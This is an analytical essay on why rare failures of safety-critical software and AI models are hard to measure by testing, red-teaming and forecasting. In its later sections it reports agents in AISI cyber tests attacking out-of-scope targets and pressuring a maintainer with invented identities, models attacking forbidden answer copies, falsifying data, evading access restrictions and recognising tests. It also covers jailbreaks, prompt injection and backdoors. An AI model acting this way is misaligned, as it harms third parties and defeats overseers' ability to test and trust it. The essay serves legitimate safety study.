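The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a tester would wait ten billion hours on average to see one failure. That is 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000, and they add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once. They looked for ways around this and found that each depended on something nobody could measure in a reasonable time.

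One possible shortcut is to predict a program's final reliability from how it improves during debugging. Engineers test the program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, then use a statistical model to extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these failure rates and calculated that the program would meet their target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in a hundred trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

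Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures show up and get repaired early, and the rest are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

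A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to rule this out from failure data except another long period of running without failure. This is worrying for neural networks, because retraining a network on its failures may change its behaviour almost anywhere, whereas a programmer who corrects one line can at least argue that the other lines still do what they did before.

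Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. As with the three grid controllers, independent versions that each fail once in a million executions would fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in a hundred million hours. Each version would need only moderate testing, because the system's much lower failure rate is calculated by multiplying the versions' individual rates.

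But the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the same test results fit any chance of system failure from zero to about 1% per hour. The voting system fails whenever two versions fail on the same input, so it fails at least as often as any pair of versions fails together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester has to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as the single program would have.

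Butler and Finelli give an example of how badly this could mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might well conclude that the versions fail independently and claim about three failures in ten billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

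The existing evidence suggests that separately written programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Different programmers apparently get the same hard cases wrong, much as AI models from four companies all recommended a nuclear launch in Touchent's study.

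Separate versions may still be worth having. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Hatton, which found that a vote of three versions failed five to nine times less often than one version. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have failed several hundred times less often. Nobody can safely extrapolate from the observed gain to failures that are thousands of times rarer. As Butler and Finelli put it, such experiments can show that a model of joint failures is wrong, but never that one is right for extremely reliable software. There is a better argument for a different approach, which pairs a complex system with one simple, thoroughly checked channel.

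### Systems that are quick to test

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly on each one, since the expected test time falls in proportion. Suppose a test takes a tenth of a second and the target is again one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system with one input an hour would need 32 years of testing, one with an input a day about 16 months, and one with an input a month 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, because systems that decide rarely usually do more work on each input, and checking the answer often takes longer than producing it.

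Computers have become much cheaper since then, and many copies of an AI model can run at once. Suppose a simulated decision by the grid controller costs a tenth of a cent. The trillion decisions needed to support a claim of ten years without a dangerous failure would then cost about a billion dollars, a large but feasible expense for a national grid. Techniques such as importance sampling might reduce the cost.

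Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, mainly whether the simulator is accurate and whether the oracle, the program that marks each answer right or wrong, is completely trustworthy. A tester can make up for an oracle that misses a random tenth of failures by running about 11% more trials, but no number of trials will reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always misses. It isn't clear who could write an oracle for a model that advises on whether to fire.

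They also point out that they never set a lower limit on the failure probability that anyone can support, although other writers often cite their original paper for a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. What testers can show depends on how much they can spend and on the system, which might be anything from a reactor protection system with a few lines of code to an air traffic control network.

### How doubt adds to the failure rate

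A result such as "95% confidence in 10⁻⁹" contains two numbers, but an operator planning for a whole grid needs one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows how to combine them safely into a single probability that the system fails on the next demand. Suppose an expert says only that they are confident to degree 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y. For example, they might be 99% confident (x = 0.01) that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 (y = 0.0001).

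The cautious answer makes every unstated detail as bad as it could be. With probability 1 − x the expert is right, and the failure probability is as high as y. With probability x the expert is wrong, and the system fails every time. The average is

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

In the example, this bound is about 0.0101, and almost all of it comes from the expert's doubt. To support a failure probability of one in a thousand, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below one in 10,000. To support one in a billion, the expert would need a doubt below one in a billion, and it is hard to imagine an honest expert being that sure of anything about a large neural network. At 95% confidence, the bound on the failure probability stays above 5%, however small y is.

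This is too pessimistic once the system has handled a demand correctly, because a system that always fails could not have done so. Bishop and colleagues therefore update the expert's beliefs on n failure-free demands and again look for the worst case. That case now places the doubt x on an intermediate failure probability, high enough to raise the bound but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the test. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any test and falls to 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands.

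The same formula also applies to a target of one in a billion. The number of failure-free demands needed before the operator can use that figure depends heavily on the expert's prior confidence that the failure probability is below half a billionth.

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is below 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free demands needed to use 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.4 million |
| 90% | 79 million |
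| 50% | 560 million |

Under the rule of three, 95% confidence in the same figure requires three billion demands. The two claims differ slightly, but strong prior confidence clearly reduces the amount of testing needed by a great deal. However, the expert needs a basis for that confidence, and Bishop and colleagues warn that people are very poor at judging extremely small probabilities.

They think an expert could more comfortably say that a program may be perfect. If the program does something simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification, it has a fair chance of containing no faults, and long operation without failure then raises that chance towards certainty. This is a sensible way to think about a shutdown system, but it doesn't easily apply to a language model, because nobody has a comparable reason to believe that a language model is free of harmful behaviour.

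### When use differs from the tests

Everything so far assumes that the test distribution and the deployment distribution are the same. The total variation distance δ measures how far apart they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of situations. The situations in which the system fails are one such set, so

failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in testing + δ.

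δ alone can't give a better bound, because the system might fail in every new situation. If testing has established a failure probability of one in a billion and δ is one in a million, the failure probability in use could be just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher. For the grid controller, a δ of one in a million could mean that it makes just one decision a day in a situation the tests left out. A new type of solar inverter or an unusual holiday might be enough to make δ that large.

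The bound describes the worst case, and a shift is often milder. If the system fails in only one in a thousand of the new situations, a δ of one in a million adds one in a billion to the failure probability. If engineers can show that no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability can rise at most tenfold. These arguments depend on knowing something about the new situations, and they don't hold against an opponent who chooses them.

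To show that fewer than one in a billion decisions fall outside the tested situations, operators would need to observe about three billion decisions in actual use, by the same rule of three. They would also need a reliable way to recognise an untested situation. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another, and did not even know how to describe the "stress" that an environment puts on software.

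Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that most software has no fixed failure probability, though they allow exceptions, such as a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020. From that record, the rule of three would support a claim of at most one failure in about 12,000 hours, but the program would have been certain to fail the next day. A million copies that each run for an hour would add up to a million hours without reaching a leap day or the point at which a counter overflows.

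Their criticism is right about careless testing, but probability is still useful. The leap-day program has a well-defined failure probability over dates drawn at random from four years, but the test covered the wrong dates. Hours of testing count as separate trials only if they vary in ways that affect whether the program fails, and testers often don't know which ways those are. Evaluation awareness is a further worry for AI models, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use.

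### Field experience and prior evidence

One objection is that people judge a system not only by tests but also by its years of use and by what its engineers know about how they built it. Civil aviation is the best example. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet had been lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to carry out its requirements correctly. They were replying to Littlewood and Strigini, who had said the aviation approach fell far short of the assurance needed.

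As a rough estimate, 20,000 jets each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 1.8 billion hours. By the rule of three, that record would support a rate of no more than about 1.7 such losses per billion hours, close to the famous target.

The record is impressive, but it covers many different programs on many types of aircraft, so it is better evidence about how the industry works than about any one program. It also became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for decades, and it leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor list several, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where a faulty sensor led the software to push the nose down as specified. They consider bad requirements the main weakness in aviation software. A neural network has no complete written requirements, so a record that excludes requirement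 errors would leave out much of what people fear from AI.

AI systems can build up experience much faster than aircraft. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users made ten requests a day, the platform would pass three billion requests in under seven months. But most of these requests probably have little in common with interpreting a jammed radar picture at night, so δ between the two uses would be close to 1 and the record would provide almost no evidence about air defence.

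The experience also has to come from the same system. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can justify carrying the old data over. If a developer replaced its model every 30 days, it would need over four million copies running continuously to collect three billion hours from each one. Carrying data over might be reasonable for some kinds of failure, but someone would have to show that the new model fails in the same situations as the old one.

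At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, prior evidence and testing together supported a more modest reliability claim for the protection software. Bishop and colleagues recount that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Industry experts couldn't agree that the quality of the development work and the checks on the code supported this figure. The reviewers then found that the plant as a whole would be safe enough if the software failed once in 1,000 demands, partly because it had a simpler hardware backup that could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands.

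The example also shows how much a backup system reduced the reliability that had to be demonstrated for the software. Requirements have since become harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that fails on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the combined figure for Sizewell B. They were also disappointed that, after twenty years, the industry still kept little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices work, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, an expert's prior confidence is partly a guess.

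When the evidence falls short, they advise not using the system, deploying it while admitting that confidence is limited, or setting a less strict target at first. They regard the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, and say engineers should not disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

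## Can red-teaming find the rare failures?

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system misbehave. In an afternoon, it can find a failure that random testing would take centuries to reach, because nearly every random trial tests a situation the system handles well. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because the searchers chose where to look.

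### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose the grid controller fails on one input in a billion. Random testing would take a billion trials on average to find one failure. A red-teamer who suspects that the controller relies too heavily on its sensors might test only contradictory readings. If one in a hundred of those makes it fail, the search would take about a hundred trials.

The red-teamer replaces the deployment distribution D with a distribution Q in which failures are common. The red-teamer can calculate the failure rate under D from the rate under Q only by knowing how much more common each failing input is under Q. A program that draws its inputs from a known formula can make this correction, called importance sampling, but a person following hunches can't. One failure is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee, but not to estimate the probability of failure in use.

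An empty search is still evidence of a kind. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that the controller contains a certain type of fault. They have hidden similar faults in other copies, and the red team found 90% of them. If the team finds nothing in the real controller, the chance that it contains such a fault falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar exercise, using an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. The 9% figure holds only for types of fault that somebody thought to hide, and only if real faults are no harder to find than the hidden ones.

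Red-teaming sometimes finds no failures only because the attacker is too weak. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI secured with expert help, without deliberately leaving a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the network in any run. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. Anyone relying on the older model's results would have thought the network was secure. However, the test favoured the attackers because there were no human defenders, AISI had turned off some protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

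### Red-teaming by people and by programs

Manual red-teaming depends on experts who know how similar systems have broken before. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. They then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the model, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Random prompts would almost never have produced this attack, because it needed several unlikely steps in the right order.

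Experts now find it harder to get past AI safeguards, but they still succeed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request. Over several generations of models, the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours. That delay would discourage a casual user but not a hostile state. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

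In automated red-teaming, one model typically writes attacks, watches how the target responds and tries again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI uses for both training and testing. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material that the target reads during a task. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

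Gray Swan, an outside company, ran a similar test with 1,810 attacks it had selected. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on Astra would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the number of attempts, since 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The rest presumably comes from differences between the attacks, and perhaps from Astra's training against GPT-Red. Neither figure measures how often Astra fails in ordinary use, where most documents contain no attack and a few contain attacks that nobody has tried before.

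### Testing agents over long tasks

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and its worst behaviour may appear only after hours of unsuccessful work. Testers therefore give agents a difficult task in a realistic environment, often with a forbidden shortcut, and review the agents' actions.

Some failures turned up in a test with a different purpose. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated network, with live internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of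 real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but the observed rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about 21% of its 43 runs. The other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. With only one event, Sol's true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 15%. The remaining five models did nothing of this kind in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their average rate could still be almost 7%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

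AISI had not designed the exercise to look for this behaviour. Staff read the records after general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They found that a faulty prompt had made some tasks look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was solvable. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but OpenAI adds that the prompt specified which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

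AISI then built a simulation based on incidents like this one, with other language models playing the part of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while Sol did so in 6.3% of AISI's runs and Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI gives a different figure for what appears to be the same evaluation (60 of 499 runs, or 12%), and it isn't clear why.

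OpenAI also reports that the attacks fell about thirtyfold, to 2 in 500 runs, when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Operators can therefore reduce failures by writing clear instructions, but a single failure rate can mislead them because real instructions are often vague.

Changing the test can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking puzzles, with a second copy of the answer hidden in a part of the test system they weren't allowed to attack. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, gave both models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data.

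| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden copy of the answer (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a research task (Apollo) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation (AISI, as Help Net Security reports it) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much safer in the three tests that OpenAI and Apollo ran, but much more dangerous in AISI's test. All four results could be accurate because each applies only to the situations in that test, as with GPT-5.2's rates of nuclear use.

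None of these failures is rare once the agent is in the right situation. Red-teaming found them because somebody thought of the situation or, in July, stumbled on it. How to spot kinds of failure that earlier models never showed is, according to AISI, an "urgent and open technical question". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives another example, in which Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before wider use inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

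Developers can also search old records for failures. After its models reached real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that no similar breach had gone unnoticed, but Anthropic was looking for a kind of failure it already knew about.

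### Training on the failures

Adversarial training uses the failures that a search finds as new training examples. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. As a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, the researchers counted it as a failure if the new sentence introduced a physical injury. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected any that seemed likely to contain an injury.

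The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly fan fiction. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to recognise, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce thousands more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team retrained the classifier after each round. The attacks produced nearly 19,000 training examples in total.

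| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier became roughly twice as hard to fool, but its failure rate on random examples didn't change. However, the random test was too small to rule out a real change. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have made the classifier several times better or worse without the test detecting it. Ziegler and colleagues had labelled 100,033 passages to find those 2,447 that described injuries. Much of the classifier's reliability came instead from a very strict threshold, which made it reject about a quarter of harmless passages. This was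 a minor problem for a story generator that could try another sentence, but a grid controller may not have another safe command to try.

Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the faults they exposed predated the retraining. This slightly eases the concern that repairs introduce new faults. But the contractors' successful attacks on the final version mostly involved borderline injuries, while the researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found more blatant ones. The contractors' results alone would have made the classifier look safer than it was.

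In a later, harsher reassessment of the project, the Redwood team said they had fallen well short of their goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on random samples or eliminated flagrant ones. They thought better choices during training might have changed the outcome, so they didn't consider this proof that the method can't work.

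Developers have since automated much of the process. Ziegler and colleagues failed to train a language model as an attacker, but OpenAI now routinely trains its models against one, GPT-Red. To check that a model hasn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it kept out of training. It also runs tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation. These attackers get a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test.

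The improvement can extend to situations not covered in training. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises that imitated its test with the forbidden answer, but it did penalise cheating on other tasks, and the rate of attacks fell from 55.4% to zero. It also warns that zero attacks on two planted targets is limited evidence about anything else, and AISI's results support this.

### How quickly the failures run out

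Christiano illustrates the difficulty of exhaustive searching by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. One machine searching for a year would then find 23 failures, and a thousand machines would find only ten more. If a million copies of the system then ran for ten years, and use exposed failures as quickly as searching did, they would encounter 14 failures that the larger search had missed.

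The doubling is an illustration, and real rates vary widely. In the debugging experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, finding the next fault took about four times longer after each repair. In Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, total running time doubled only about once every 25 failures. Redwood's contractors needed twice as long to find a failure after its system was trained on nearly 19,000 examples. In Christiano's model, removing a single failure would have that effect. Perhaps most of those examples belonged to a few broad types, or perhaps the training fixed each type only partly.

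Christiano mainly suggests making the searcher's job easier. The searcher could be more capable than the system it attacks, or use tools that reveal what the system is computing. It could also look for warning signs inside the network without constructing a complete situation that triggers the failure, an approach called relaxed adversarial training.

The post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that finding and fixing failures one by one can't work when most of the risk comes from rare events. Its example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. The post calculates 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems could arise. This counts each group of six many times, and there are about 1.2 billion distinct groups. That is still too many for engineers to check by hand, and fixing one problem might not help with the others.

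One commenter objects that having many possible failures doesn't make failure likely. Suppose the total failure probability is one in a million per decision. If ten faults account for half of it, fixing those ten halves the risk. If the probability is spread evenly over 1.2 billion faults, fixing ten thousand of them reduces the risk by less than a thousandth of one percent. The argument depends on how the probability is distributed, which nobody knows in advance for a new system.

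Another reply is that large technology companies do build complicated software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. The post's defender answers that this software is still full of bugs, and that the companies would not survive if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody. The commenter then refines the point, saying that a product becomes useful once its failure rate falls below some threshold, and that testing can achieve this in some fields but not in others. This seems right. A word processor that loses one document in a hundred thousand may be good enough, but the grid controller needs a failure probability of a few in a trillion.

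Some failures come from outside the parts of a system that engineers test. In 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, accidentally connected part of its testing system to the real stock market, where it placed random orders. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but the firm never recovered. A red team that attacked only the trading program would have missed the fault, because it was in how staff had installed the program.

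The long-tail argument is weaker for a system that learns general lessons, because one correction may remove millions of related failures. A participant in the discussion suggests that any AI capable of causing a catastrophe would have to generalise well, and so would cope with most unfamiliar cases. But such an AI's abilities might generalise better than its goals, and Astra's results fit this counterargument better. Astra is more capable than Sol and respects most boundaries more reliably, but it completed forbidden attacks more often in AISI's simulation.

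### Models that recognise a test

Red-teaming assumes that a system which fails in use would also fail in a test of the same situation. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, weakens this assumption. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing.

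By 2026, models often mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. In Apollo's tests, reported in the Astra system card, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

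More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Agents can also infer a lot from small clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, and had worked out when some of the research had taken place.

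How much this matters depends on when the model notices. Suppose it misbehaves with probability p when it suspects nothing and always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share a of runs, and its suspicion has nothing to do with the temptation to misbehave, the measured rate is

(1 − a)p.

At Astra's maximum rate of 50.6%, testing would understate the risk by a factor of about two, which is easy to correct. But a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it might never fail a test, and then more tests wouldn't help.

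OpenAI partly checked whether Astra behaved better than Sol because it suspected it was being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. Such suspicion therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but the check only detects suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

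Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in reality. A model that thinks the internet is fake may attack targets that it would leave alone if it believed they were real. Astra often considered whether the internet was fake in AISI's simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. AISI doesn't know how much this affected its behaviour. But models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A controller that mistakes a real emergency for a drill would be dangerous even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

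### Faults that someone has hidden

Rare failures are hardest to find when the developer wants to hide them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a fault that no efficient tester can find by trying inputs. The developer uses a secret key to create inputs that trigger the fault, and anyone without the key would have to break the cryptography to find one. For some simple types of network, they proved under a further assumption that even a tester who can read the entire network can't tell that it contains the fault.

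"Efficient" is used here in a technical sense that excludes trying every possible input. That would eventually expose the fault, but with a long enough secret it would take far longer than anyone could wait. Better red-teaming doesn't solve the problem unless someone also discovers how to break the cryptography.

The theorem shows that such faults can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Christiano's adversary only has to find mistakes that nobody hid on purpose, and cryptography doesn't protect those. Everyday inputs are also very unlikely to trigger a planted fault, so the fault adds almost nothing to the probability of failure in normal use. A probabilistic guarantee for normal operation could therefore be correct even if a worst-case guarantee for the same system was false. An enemy who obtained the secret could trigger the fault deliberately.

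Someone who controls only part of a model's training data may also be able to plant a fault, though not necessarily one with the same mathematical protection. In October 2025 AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. A military buyer therefore needs to know who trained a model and where the data came from, as well as how the model performed in tests. If the buyer can't establish that, it has to rely on limiting what the model's commands can do.

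## Can rare failures be forecast from smaller tests?

Red-teaming can find a rare failure without showing how often it will happen, and counting failures directly takes far too many trials. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a rare failure's probability from tests too small to reliably produce it. One method extrapolates from the riskiest inputs in a small test. Another deliberately makes the failure common, counts how often it happens, and corrects for the increase. Both can work fairly well for probabilities down to about one in 100,000, but nobody has checked them anywhere near the few-in-a-trillion level required of the grid controller.

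### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's answers are partly random, so each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 queries and every answer is safe. Some of those queries may still have been much more likely than others to produce an unsafe answer, a difference that a simple count of passes misses. The pattern among the highest probabilities is a clue to what a larger set of queries would contain.

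Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above Q(100), and the riskiest 0.001% have probabilities above Q(100,000). The method estimates Q(100,000) from a test of perhaps 1,000 queries, in four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
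3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

At the score that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so the line gives

−log n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

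The forecast is then Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The paper's formula has log n − b instead of log n + b, presumably a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line before it.

For example, suppose 1% of queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The slope a is then about −5.68 and b is about −19.5.

| Riskiest share of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Probability p where it starts |
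|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold step multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. A test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly show no failure, yet a deployment with 100,000 queries should include about one with a 1.7% chance or more of a harmful answer. (With the misprinted sign, the formula would put the start of the riskiest 1% at about 99% instead of the measured one in a million.)

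The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the tester had measured the start of the riskiest 0.1% as half or double the value above, the forecast for the riskiest 0.001% would have been 0.6% or 3.9%. In a test of 1,000 queries, that measurement depends on a single query.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight at high scores. They support this assumption with an analogy to how language models improve in training and with the fit to their data.

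The assumption that the line never bends implies that Q(n) approaches 100% as n grows, so some query will eventually produce the behaviour almost every time. If a controller had a hard limit on its failures, such as an interlock that blocked every dangerous command, its line would have to bend, but a test of 1,000 queries might not reach the bend. The method can therefore indicate that a system is likely to fail at scale, but it can't establish a worst-case guarantee.

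### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They used the small sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the larger ones. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and the untuned base version of each.

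Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all combinations of sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

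Underestimates of risk are the dangerous errors, because they make a system look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. It therefore tends to overestimate risk, which is acceptable in a safety test, but an operator can't tell which forecasts are too low.

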